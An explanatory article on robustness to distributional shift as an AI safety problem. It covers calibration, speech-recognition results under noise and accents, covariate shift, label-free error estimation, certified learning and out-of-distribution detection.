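# Robustness to distributional shift as a concrete problem in AI safety

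## The problem as the 2016 paper states it

Distributional shift is a mismatch between the data a machine learning system learns from and the data it is used on. The system learns rules from examples. A speech recognizer learns from recordings with transcripts, and a medical classifier learns from scans with diagnoses. How well the rules work on new cases depends on how closely those cases resemble the examples. A system is robust to distributional shift if it still behaves acceptably when the resemblance is poor, which can mean getting the answer right or, failing that, signalling that the answer is doubtful.

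Statisticians had worked on distributional shift for years before it became a topic in AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did much to make it one, listing it last among five research problems. The paper covers accidents, cases where a designer had a task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. Its six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted problems they could study experimentally with the systems of the day, and thought that debates about superintelligence could become needlessly speculative. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, calling all five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

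Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. In the first group, the designer writes down the wrong objective function, the formal score the system learns to maximize. In the second, the objective is right but is impractical to evaluate often, and the system extrapolates badly from a few evaluations. Distributional shift belongs to the third group, in which the objective is right and a system with perfect beliefs would behave well, but the actual system makes bad decisions because its training data is too thin or poorly chosen, or its model is too simple. The other four problems are negative side effects (damage done on the way to a goal), reward hacking (scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose), scalable oversight (supervision when feedback is rare) and safe exploration (trial and error without disastrous trials).

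### The examples

The paper's running example is a fictional cleaning robot. In factories it has learned that harsh chemicals clean floors well, and it goes on using them in an office, where they do a lot of harm. Its objective of clean floors suits both places, but the same action has different effects. An office may also contain pets, which the robot has never encountered and tries to wash with soap, treating an unfamiliar input as a familiar one. Elsewhere the paper gives the reverse case, in which habits learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

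"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses speech recognition as an example. A recognizer trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones, and some of its authors had seen such systems assign high confidence to wrong transcriptions. When that happens, the output gives no sign that the transcription is wrong.

The medical case is the clearest example of why that matters. A classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. In a clinic that sends only doubtful cases to a doctor, the doctor would review the same error at 55% confidence but not at 99%. An error like this, which the system makes so confidently that nothing prompts a check, is a silent failure.

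An autonomous agent may act without a human checking its decisions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of an agent that runs a power grid and wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage in some region, so it sends more power and overloads the grid. The misperception makes sending more power seem urgent and an overload seem unlikely.

A safety check added in response can fail on the same unfamiliar inputs if it is also a learned model. For example, an engineer might require a vision model to confirm that a route is clear before a vehicle moves. The vision model has its own training distribution, and an unfamiliar scene that causes the driving system to make an error may also cause the check to fail, without warning, when it is needed.

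### Two distributions and a two-part goal

Amodei and colleagues suppose that a model learns from a training distribution, p0, and is then used on a test distribution, p\*. Each distribution gives the probabilities with which different inputs and correct answers occur, p0 in the training data and p\* in the situations met in use. Any difference between the two is distributional shift. They acknowledge that this setup is a simplification, since in many applications the data drifts gradually instead of jumping from one fixed distribution to another.

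Labels, the correct answers attached to inputs, are plentiful under p0 and scarce or absent under p\*. For example, one hospital may train a classifier on thousands of scans with confirmed diagnoses, and a second hospital may want to use it because its own scans have no diagnoses yet. Developers therefore usually can't measure the error rate in the new setting and retrain the model if it is too high, even when doing so would help.

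The goal is for the model to often perform well on p\* and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or request human input. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a companion announcement, describes the second part as the ability to "at least fail gracefully". This part is more attainable when p\* looks nothing like p0, because a model may be unable to give accurate answers but could still correctly report that its error rate is high.

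"Knowing" here has a measurable meaning, calibration: the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Suppose a recognizer transcribes 1,000 words of clean speech, giving 800 of them 90% confidence and the other 200 60% confidence. If 720 of the first group and 120 of the second are correct, it is perfectly calibrated. Now add traffic noise. The confidences stay the same, but only 480 and 80 words are correct, which is 60% and 40%. The standard summary, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighting each by its size:

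ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the noisy case, that gives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28 percentage points. A different recognizer that got the same 560 words right, but whose confidences matched its accuracy, would be much safer to build on.

Besides being calibrated, good confidence scores have to separate right words from wrong ones. A recognizer that gave every word 56% confidence would have no calibration error on this audio, but its scores would be useless for finding the mistakes. Some of the later evidence concerns only how well scores separate right words from wrong ones.

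### The brittle contract

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also borrows the idea of a contract from software engineering, which states what a piece of code requires of its input and what it guarantees in return. The paper argues that most machine learning systems have an implicit contract that is "extremely brittle", because it assures good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical. In the paper's view, this is the most important way in which learned components fall short of ordinary software, since the condition is rarely met in practice and hard to check. A programmer can check in one line that the input to a square-root routine is non-negative, but not that an audio input comes from the same distribution as the training audio.

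"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls for weaker contracts that are easier to reason about. One version would require the training and test distributions to match only in certain respects. The covariate shift assumption, under which the frequency of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not, is a contract of this sort, though it is untestable. Another version would guarantee that a known, cautious policy can always bring the system back to a safe region. A third would alter a trained model until specified safety properties hold.

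*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) illustrates how the brittle contract can fail in practice. It compares voice models that process audio directly with pipelines that transcribe speech and pass the transcript to a language model. Google's Gemini beat one such pipeline by 2.0 percentage points at judging the sentiment of clearly recorded sentences, but trailed it by 5.6 points when background chatter was as loud as the speaker. A team that relied on the clean-speech benchmark would have chosen the worse system for a noisy room.

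### The speech experiment, ten years on

As a test, Amodei and colleagues proposed training a state-of-the-art speech recognizer on a standard dataset (they cite a corpus based on the *Wall Street Journal*) so that it gives well-calibrated results, "if not necessarily good results", on other test sets such as noisy and accented speech. This must not harm performance on the original data. They would have been even more impressed by a single method that did the same for sentiment analysis and computer vision.

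By late 2026, recognizers had far exceeded the proposal's goal for accuracy, but they had met its goal for calibration mainly where developers could supply examples of the new conditions in advance.

Much of the gain in accuracy came from enlarging p0. OpenAI's recognizer Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio, so an accent outside a 2016 system's training distribution may be well inside Whisper's. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognizers, including Whisper, on real recordings. They report word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and invented words divided by the number spoken. The rate ranged from 2.2% to 6.8% on English with non-native accents. Human listeners averaged 4.7% on samples from the whole benchmark.

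Error rates rise sharply outside that region. No system got below 18.2% on English-speaking children. On regional accents of Mandarin, one recognizer had an error rate of 7.5%, while the other six ranged from 37.9% to 62.5%. Adding short bursts of noise between stretches of conversational English raised the average error rate from 19.9% to 87.6%, but doing the same to English read aloud raised it only from 4.1% to 6.7%. Synthetic test data can hide these errors. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on synthetic children's voices and 21.7% on real ones.

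*Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) found similar results for British accents in a banking setting, using recordings of 90 people asking questions about their spending. The average word error rate was 6.0% on the clean recordings and 28.6% under the hardest simulated conditions, which combined poor devices, compression and faint speech. One streaming setup had an error rate of 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else.

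These figures don't show whether the recognizers' confidence fell along with their accuracy. The closest test to the 2016 experiment is in Jia and Van hamme (2026), *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*. They trained a recognizer from scratch on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, and tested it on Common Voice, which volunteers record on their own equipment. Word error rate rose from 4.6% to 45.8% and calibration error per word rose from 1.7% to 23.8%, the pattern that the 2016 paper described. The test included only US accents, so an accent test in the original sense would presumably be harder.

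Jia and Van hamme also built a tiny add-on network that takes the recognizer's internal scores and outputs a corrected confidence. It doesn't change the transcript, so it meets the condition about not harming the original performance. When trained only on LibriSpeech, the add-on barely helped on Common Voice. When it was trained on 20,000 labelled Common Voice utterances, calibration error dropped to 2.3%. But the 2016 formulation assumes that labelled data from p\* is missing, and Jia and Van hamme write that their method fails under serious mismatch.

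Whisper, which had far broader training, holds up better. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, mixed speech-like noise into 400 test sentences at levels from +10 decibels (speech well above the noise) through 0 (equal power) down to −18 (noise about 60 times as powerful). Accuracy began to fall fast below 0, while calibration stayed roughly level until somewhere between −5 and −10. Between those points, a medium-sized Whisper model transcribes badly but its confidence drops accordingly, which is what the proposal asked for. In louder noise, its confidence no longer matches its accuracy. In the worst noise, 22% of the word fragments it produced were wrong but had more than 70% confidence, against 5% in mild noise. These figures somewhat understate the problem, since the researchers removed obviously invented text before measuring.

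Their own add-on also depends on familiar conditions. It was trained on audio between −18 and −5 decibels and helps in that range, but it makes calibration worse between −5 and +5 decibels, where it had no training examples.

| Test audio | Calibration error, recognizer alone | With add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Van hamme: LibriSpeech (same source as training) | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Common Voice, add-on trained on LibriSpeech | 23.8% | 18.6% |
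| Common Voice, add-on trained on Common Voice | 23.8% | 2.3% |
| Huo and colleagues: noise at +5 to +10 dB | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| Noise at −5 to 0 dB | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| Noise at −15 to −10 dB | 11.2% | 6.1% |
| Noise at −18 to −15 dB | 24.0% | 13.5% |

Speech recognizers' confidence scores separate right words from wrong ones only weakly, even without much shift. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) flagged every word below a confidence threshold in the output of nine recognizers, choosing the best threshold for each transcript in hindsight. The flags missed about half the errors, and about half the flags fell on correct words. When 36 people corrected transcripts with low-confidence words underlined, they removed no more errors than without the underlining.

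Better confidence scores are possible. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, retrained a copy of Whisper on Common Voice alone to judge transcripts word by word, then tested it on eight other datasets. The chance that a correct word scored higher than a wrong one rose from 69% to 90% on recordings of dinner parties, but only from 74% to 77% on VoxPopuli, another English dataset. The improvement in ranking therefore carried over to unfamiliar data. However, the team recalibrated the scores before computing the one measure that depends on their actual values, so the experiment doesn't show whether words scored at 80% would be correct 80% of the time in a new setting.

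A speech recognizer can also leave a gap instead of guessing. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, trained the smallest Whisper model to write a placeholder for speech it could not recognize. They scored transcripts by the share of correct words minus a penalty for errors. The penalty for a placeholder was about half that for a wrong word, based on the preferences of 42 listeners. Training raised the score by 0.02 on clean speech, without reducing accuracy, and by 0.27 when noise was as loud as the voice. However, their training sets had the same kind of noise at the same levels as the test sets.

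Whisper's large version produced text for 40.3% of inputs that contained no speech, according to a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Such inputs should be easy, since the correct transcript is blank. The text it produced was often a stock phrase of the kind found in subtitles.

The banking recordings of Haq and colleagues contain both kinds of failure. One recognizer transcribed "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" as "Hi Monte Santesco last year", and the assistant gave no answer, so the customer could ask again. In other recordings, "60" days was transcribed as "sixteen" or "six". The assistant then added up the spending for the wrong period and returned the total with no sign of an error.

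## Predicting well when conditions change

Developers who can collect labelled examples from the new conditions can retrain on them, which is how the speech add-ons became well calibrated. The 2016 paper concentrates on the case where no such labels are available. In that case, any method has to rely on the assumption that something stays the same when conditions change, and the methods differ mainly in what that something is.

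### Reweighting the training data

The best-known assumption is covariate shift, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced in 2000. Under this assumption, the distribution of inputs x may change between training and use, but the distribution of outputs y given x stays the same, so p0(y|x) = p\*(y|x). In speech recognition, for example, noisy recordings may be rare in training and common in use, but any given recording has the same correct transcript in both.

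If that holds, developers can reuse the old examples by correcting their frequencies. Let e(x) be a model's average error on input x. Its error in use is then

Σ p\*(x) · e(x) = Σ p0(x) · [p\*(x) / p0(x)] · e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, where labels exist, with each example weighted by p\*(x)/p0(x). This method is called importance weighting. Developers can also use the weights to retrain the model with more emphasis on the inputs it will receive most often.

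Suppose that 90% of the training recordings are clean and 10% are noisy, but in use 10% are clean and 90% are noisy. A recognizer gets 2% of clean recordings and 30% of noisy ones wrong, so its error on the training distribution is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8%. Each recording's weight is the share of its type in use divided by the share in training, which is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for a clean recording and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a noisy one. The weighted training error is 0.9 × 1/9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 × 30 = 27.2%, which equals the error in use.

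Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted examples now determine the result. Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. In this case, 1,000 training recordings have an effective sample size of only about 123. If just 1% of the training recordings were noisy, it would be about 12. Each of the ten noisy recordings would have a weight of 90, so one more mistake among them would raise the estimated error rate by nine percentage points. With no noisy recordings, the method fails, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero and the clean recordings contain no information about errors on noisy ones.

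Developers have to estimate the weights because real inputs don't come sorted into two kinds. A common method is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from inputs seen in use, with equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a recording a 90% chance of coming from use, the recording's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, worked out how many examples it takes to estimate the average of an unknown bounded quantity, such as a model's error, to within ε of its true value under p\*. When both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped) in d dimensions and close to each other, a number of examples proportional to d²/ε² is enough. For other distributions, the bound depends on B, roughly the largest value of p\*(x)/p0(x) on all but a small share of inputs. Given good enough estimates of the two distributions, about B²/ε²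 labelled examples suffice if the algorithm discards those with an estimated ratio above B. This was surprising because researchers widely believed that estimating the two distributions separately and dividing one by the other was too error-prone.

Adil and Błasiok also gave the first guarantee for estimating the weights with logistic regression, a simple classifier that here separates training inputs from test inputs. The bound grows as B⁴/ε⁸, where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256. If the training and test inputs don't overlap, no algorithm can succeed, even one given both distributions exactly.

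### When the same input has a different answer

Now suppose the noisy recordings come from a warehouse where staff use product names that sound like ordinary words. The sounds are the same as before, but the correct transcripts are different, and the recognizer's error on noisy speech is 50% instead of 30%. Its error in use is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 50 = 45.2%. The weighted estimate is still 27.2%, because it depends only on the old labels and on how often each kind of input occurs. More unlabelled recordings from the warehouse would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

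The covariate shift assumption is untestable, so a system that relies on it can fail silently, as Amodei and colleagues warn.

Recent experiments show that monitoring tools can also miss changes in p(y|x). In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a change in p(y|x) alone produced exactly zero change in every label-free warning measure in both domains tested. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a detector for harmful shifts in tabular data. When only p(y|x) changed, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but detection stayed at baseline on nine of ten datasets.

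A few labels help a great deal here. If someone checks 100 noisy recordings from the warehouse by hand, they should find about 30 mistakes at the old error rate, give or take 5, so finding 50 would be strong evidence that the rate has risen. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) applies this idea to conditions that change gradually. The method tracks the unlabelled data from one step to the next, estimates how uncertain its accuracy forecast has become, and requests labels for selected points.

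### Other assumptions about what stays fixed

A model family is well specified if it contains the true relation between inputs and answers. In that case a single model is best under both p0 and p\*, so reweighting is unnecessary. The remaining uncertainty comes from finite data.

Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, base an error estimate on this idea. They fit a model to the training labels and use it to generate artificial labels for the training and test inputs. They then refit the model on the artificial training labels, count its errors on the artificial test labels, and average over many rounds. In a simulation with 50 features and 100 training examples, the estimate tracked the true test error better than cross-validation, the standard practice of testing on held-out training data. However, if the model that generates the artificial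 labels is inaccurate, the labels will be too.

The true relation is often more complicated than any model family a designer specifies. Amodei and colleagues suggest using very expressive families, such as large neural networks or even all computer programs, but note that finite data can identify only fairly short programs. If the true relation requires a longer program, the family is still misspecified in practice.

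A different assumption is that the frequency of each answer changes, but the inputs that go with it stay the same. In a flu season, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before. This assumption can be partly tested without labels, because the symptoms seen in the clinic should be a mixture of the known flu and non-flu patterns. If no mixture fits, the assumption is wrong. However, the method needs a full model of the inputs, and errors in such models tend to do even more damage.

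Partially specified models make fewer assumptions. The 2016 paper gives the example of a linear regression, y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, where w\* is a fixed set of coefficients and v is noise. The only assumption about the noise is that it averages zero at every x, so its distribution can have any shape and can be wider for some inputs than for others. This is enough to recover w\* from the training data, and w\* gives the smallest squared error however the frequencies of inputs change. For example, if electricity demand rises by the same amount for every degree, a line fitted on mild days also works in a heat wave. But if demand starts rising faster above 30 degrees, the line will be wrong in a heat wave, and data from mild days can't show this.

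Economists have developed many tools of this kind. In 2016 it was an open question whether they could scale to the complicated problems of machine learning.

### Estimating error without labels

A developer may be able to estimate a trained model's error rate on unlabelled data from p\* by modelling only its mistakes, without modelling the world. Amodei and colleagues call this task unsupervised risk estimation.

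One way to estimate accuracy without labels is to assume that several models make independent mistakes. If three models answer the same yes-or-no questions, each one's accuracy can be written as (1 + b)/2, where b is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If their mistakes are independent, then for any two models, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their b values. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Assuming the first model does better than guessing, its b is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. But if the same background noise misleads all three models in the same way, they will agree more often and look more accurate than they are.

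Most recent methods for estimating a model's accuracy in new conditions rely on its confidence. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. A better one uses labelled data from the old conditions to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of answers below it equals the model's error rate. The share of answers below the same threshold in the new conditions is then the estimated error rate there.

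Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared their method for estimating a model's error rate with nine earlier ones on 18 image test sets. Estimates based only on a model's own outputs inherit its biases, so their method also uses the outputs of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. The table gives the gap between estimated and true error rates, in percentage points.

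| Estimate based on | Average miss | Best test set | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 13.8 | 3.7 | 23.6 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| Agreement between trained models | 14.9 | 6.0 | 31.3 |
| Confidence threshold | 8.5 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| Best earlier method | 6.7 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| Li and colleagues, with CLIP | 6.5 | 2.1 | 12.4 |

An average miss of 6.5 points is small enough to distinguish a model that still works from one that has collapsed, but too large to certify that an error rate is below 5%. The CLIP version did worst on handwritten digits, where plain average confidence missed by only 2.0 points, so a developer can't choose a method by its average alone.

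Results also vary between studies. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) found that the confidence threshold's accuracy estimates were off by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for a standard collection of small images. Li and colleagues, who included networks saved at different stages of training, found an error of 12.0 points on natural variants of the same collection. Liu and colleagues' own method learns which regions of a model's raw scores contain correct answers. It treats the answer to any input far from all these regions as a random guess, which is a sensible default under shift. The method's two versions were off by 0.3 to 7.3 points on the vision and language tests, though an older method did better on corrupted images.

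In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train an estimator on data from many earlier models, pairing a description of each shift with the resulting accuracy. The estimator can then evaluate a model not included in its training data. However, a kind of shift missing from the estimator's own training distribution could mislead both the estimator and the model.

All these methods need some link between the old labels and the new ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that label-free estimators commonly assume p(y|x) hasn't changed.

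### Certifying a classifier on new data

The estimates above come without a guarantee. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) obtain one by letting the learning algorithm reject the test inputs as a whole. The algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability. If the algorithm accepts, the classifier's error on p\* is at most ε. If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm must accept, which rules out always rejecting. The test inputs may follow any distribution.

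Their general algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of input features, such as the average of x₁² or of x₁x₂:

1. Compute every moment up to some degree k on the test inputs.
2. Reject if any of them differs noticeably from its value under the training distribution.
3. Otherwise, fit the best polynomial of degree k to the training labels, and classify each new input by whether the polynomial is positive or negative there.

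The proof applies to classifiers that always lie between two polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the training inputs. The squared gap is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the inputs. If the training and test moments match, the average squared gap is therefore about as small on the test inputs, and the fitted polynomial remains accurate.

The computation required grows quickly. With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4. A faster method works for halfspaces (classifiers with a flat boundary) whose boundary passes through the origin. It locates the boundary so precisely that only a thin wedge of inputs remains in doubt, then checks that few test inputs fall in the wedge. For some other classes, such as convex regions, Klivans and colleagues proved that certification takes time exponential in the number of features, far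 more than ordinary learning takes.

The certificate still needs an assumption about labels. The basic version assumes that one function gives the correct labels in both training and use. The more general version instead uses λ, the smallest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. The guaranteed error is then ε plus a term proportional to λ, and Klivans and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on λ.

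Suppose the inputs keep the same distribution but the correct yes-or-no answer flips for 20% of them. Every classifier is wrong about each flipped input either in training or in use, so λ is at least 20%. The moments still match, so the algorithm accepts. The guarantee remains true but now permits a large error. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) notes that λ can't generally be estimated without test labels, so this problem can't be detected from the available data. The paper tightens the guarantee by removing a separate term for training error, but the guarantee still depends on λ.

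Certified learning also requires assumptions about the training inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that without such assumptions, certified learning of even halfspaces is as hard as problems that have resisted efficient algorithms for decades. They also showed that an algorithm that rejects whole test sets can be converted into one that rejects single inputs, which is closer to OOD detection. The largest models with such certificates are still small. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for networks with one hidden layer.

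### Training on many distributions

The last and least theoretical proposal is to train a model on several distributions at once, in the hope that if it does well on all of them, it will also do well on a new one. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) reports that one of its authors had seen this work for speech recognition. There are two reasons to expect it to work. First, a classifier that has seen cows only on grass may use the grass to identify them, and adding pictures of cows on beaches and in barns makes that unreliable. Varied training is a candidate remedy for wrong goals for the same reason. Second, more varied data leaves fewer situations outside the training distribution.

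Researchers test the idea by training a model on some domains and testing it on one they left out. PACS, a common benchmark, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. The simplest approach pools the training domains and minimizes the average error. Other methods also try to make the model ignore differences between domains. CORAL, for example, pushes a network's internal features toward having the same statistics in every domain.

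Special methods have gained little over simply pooling the training data. In a table of PACS results in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), pooling scores 85.5% and ten special methods score between 82.6% and 86.3%. Only two of the ten beat pooling, both by less than a point. Such leads can also shrink or reverse when the experiments are rerun. On OfficeHome, a benchmark of everyday objects, the special method CORAL had a published lead over pooling of 68.7% to 66.5%. In the new runs reported in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), the lead was 67.3% to 67.1%. On wildlife photographs from unfamiliar locations, CORAL's lead of 1.5 points became a deficit of 7.4.

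When p(y|x) differs between domains, pooling is provably worse than a method that uses each input's domain, according to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025). For example, a fever may point to malaria in one country and to flu in another, and a pooled model would average the two.

Pretraining, the broad training that a network gets before a developer adapts it to a task, matters much more than the choice among these methods. *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) compares different kinds of pretraining on PACS using the same network design. Accuracy at sorting images into known and new categories was 73.3% with DINO, 87.7% with its successor DINOv2, which learned from far more images, and 90.1% with CLIP. Broad pretraining isn't enough by itself, since an older network design scored only 25.4% with CLIP, well below the 55.0% it scored with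 ordinary ImageNet pretraining. On networks with strong pretraining, the gains from other special methods often shrink to nearly zero or turn negative, as the experiments in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) show.

It is harder to tell whether broad pretraining makes a network robust or just makes the test data familiar. The web is full of sketches and cartoons, so a PACS sketch that is unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs may be familiar to CLIP. The PACS scores would be high in either case. A clean test would be to remove every sketch from the pretraining data and then test on sketches. Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training data in a 2022 paper cited by Li and colleagues, which fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it. The speech results also fit this explanation, since recognizers with huge training sets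 handled many accents well but still did badly on children's speech.

TabPFN, a model for tabular data, was pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets, so familiarity with the real test data can't explain its performance. It reads a set of labelled examples and makes predictions for new rows. Nguyen and colleagues found that its accuracy at identifying types of forest fell from 90% to 7% when the new rows came from different elevations than the labelled examples. They also tested a version pretrained on synthetic data that drifted over time, to prepare it for shift. Over 15 datasets, this version's accuracy under shift averaged 1.4 points lower than the standard version's. It gained 3.8 points on the forest data and lost 8.0 on PACS. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the losses to pretraining on smooth change over time, which doesn't resemble a jump from photographs to sketches.

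## Noticing unfamiliar inputs and responding to them

A doctor using a model at a new hospital needs to know which scans to check, and an estimate of the model's error rate there doesn't identify them. The system has to assess each input as it arrives, usually through out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A detector scores each input by how different it looks from the training data and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

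### Two standard scores

Most detectors reuse a classifier that developers have already trained for some other task. The last layer of such a network outputs one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In 2016, a few months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the largest of these probabilities as a score. If zₖ is the logit of class k, the maximum softmax probability is

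MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and a low value marks the input as foreign.

Suppose a classifier was trained only on cats and dogs, and its detector flags any input whose highest class probability is below 80%. A picture of an airplane gets a logit of 6 for dog and 1 for cat, perhaps because the pointed nose resembles a snout. The probability of dog is then e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹), or 99%, so the airplane passes as a dog. A real dog that looks a little like a cat gets logits of 1.0 for dog and 0.8 for cat. Its probability of dog is only 55%, so the detector flags it.

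The Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2018, uses the network's features instead. These are the list of numbers e(x) that the network computes just before the logits. Developers average the features of each class's training images to get a centre μₖ, and describe the spread around the centres with a covariance matrix Σ. The score is the distance to the nearest centre,

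M(x) = minₖ (e(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μₖ)

and a high value marks the input as foreign. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to features that hardly vary in the training data. If the features are uncorrelated, being 2 units off on a feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds (2/1)² = 4, while being 1 unit off on a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds (1/0.1)² = 100. This score would catch the airplane if its features lay far from both centres, however confident the classifier was.

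Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarizes its performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

### The case against these detectors

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither softmax probability nor Mahalanobis distance measures the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. A low softmax probability means that the classifier is uncertain which of its labels applies, and a large Mahalanobis distance means that the input has produced unusual features. Training a classifier only to separate cats from dogs also doesn't require it to learn the features that distinguish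 both from airplanes.

In one experiment, a network learned to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then tested on pictures of dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, because its training had never required it to tell the two apart. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

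Networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, have the same weakness. To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images. A real detector wouldn't have the foreign images to learn from, but even with them the classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful feature directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one kind of foreign image made other kinds harder to detect. To choose the right directions, a developer would have to know in advance what the foreign inputs will look like.

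Softmax scores failed in both of the ways that the airplane and the ambiguous dog illustrate. On average over 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones. Familiar photographs that contained several objects got low confidence, and the scores separated them from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The results were worse for text. A language model could judge with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another, but a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 92% of the inputs from each of two other datasets. One of those datasets has the same task with different sentences, so the model's confidence there may have been justified.

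Larger models and more pretraining help slowly. The largest network in the study, a version of DINOv2, still had more than 5% unavoidable error on a hard test set, and the best practical detector did worse than that. Other remedies have their own problems:

- Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate how unsure a model is because its training data is limited. This uncertainty shrinks as data accumulates, even though foreign inputs are as foreign as before.
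- Training a network to be unsure about sample outliers improved detection on most test sets, but it cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- An extra "none of these" class works only if the examples of it resemble what turns up later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.

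A generative model learns the probability p(x) of each input x under the training distribution. This isn't enough to determine whether x is foreign, which depends on the ratio p(x|foreign)/p(x), even though the method looks more principled. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that has learned the familiar curve exactly rates −2 and +2 as equally foreign, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its centre far to the left, ranks inputs by how far right they are and gets 0.92, the best possible. Detection also improved steadily on real images as the researchers made a model of ImageNet features fit the data worse.

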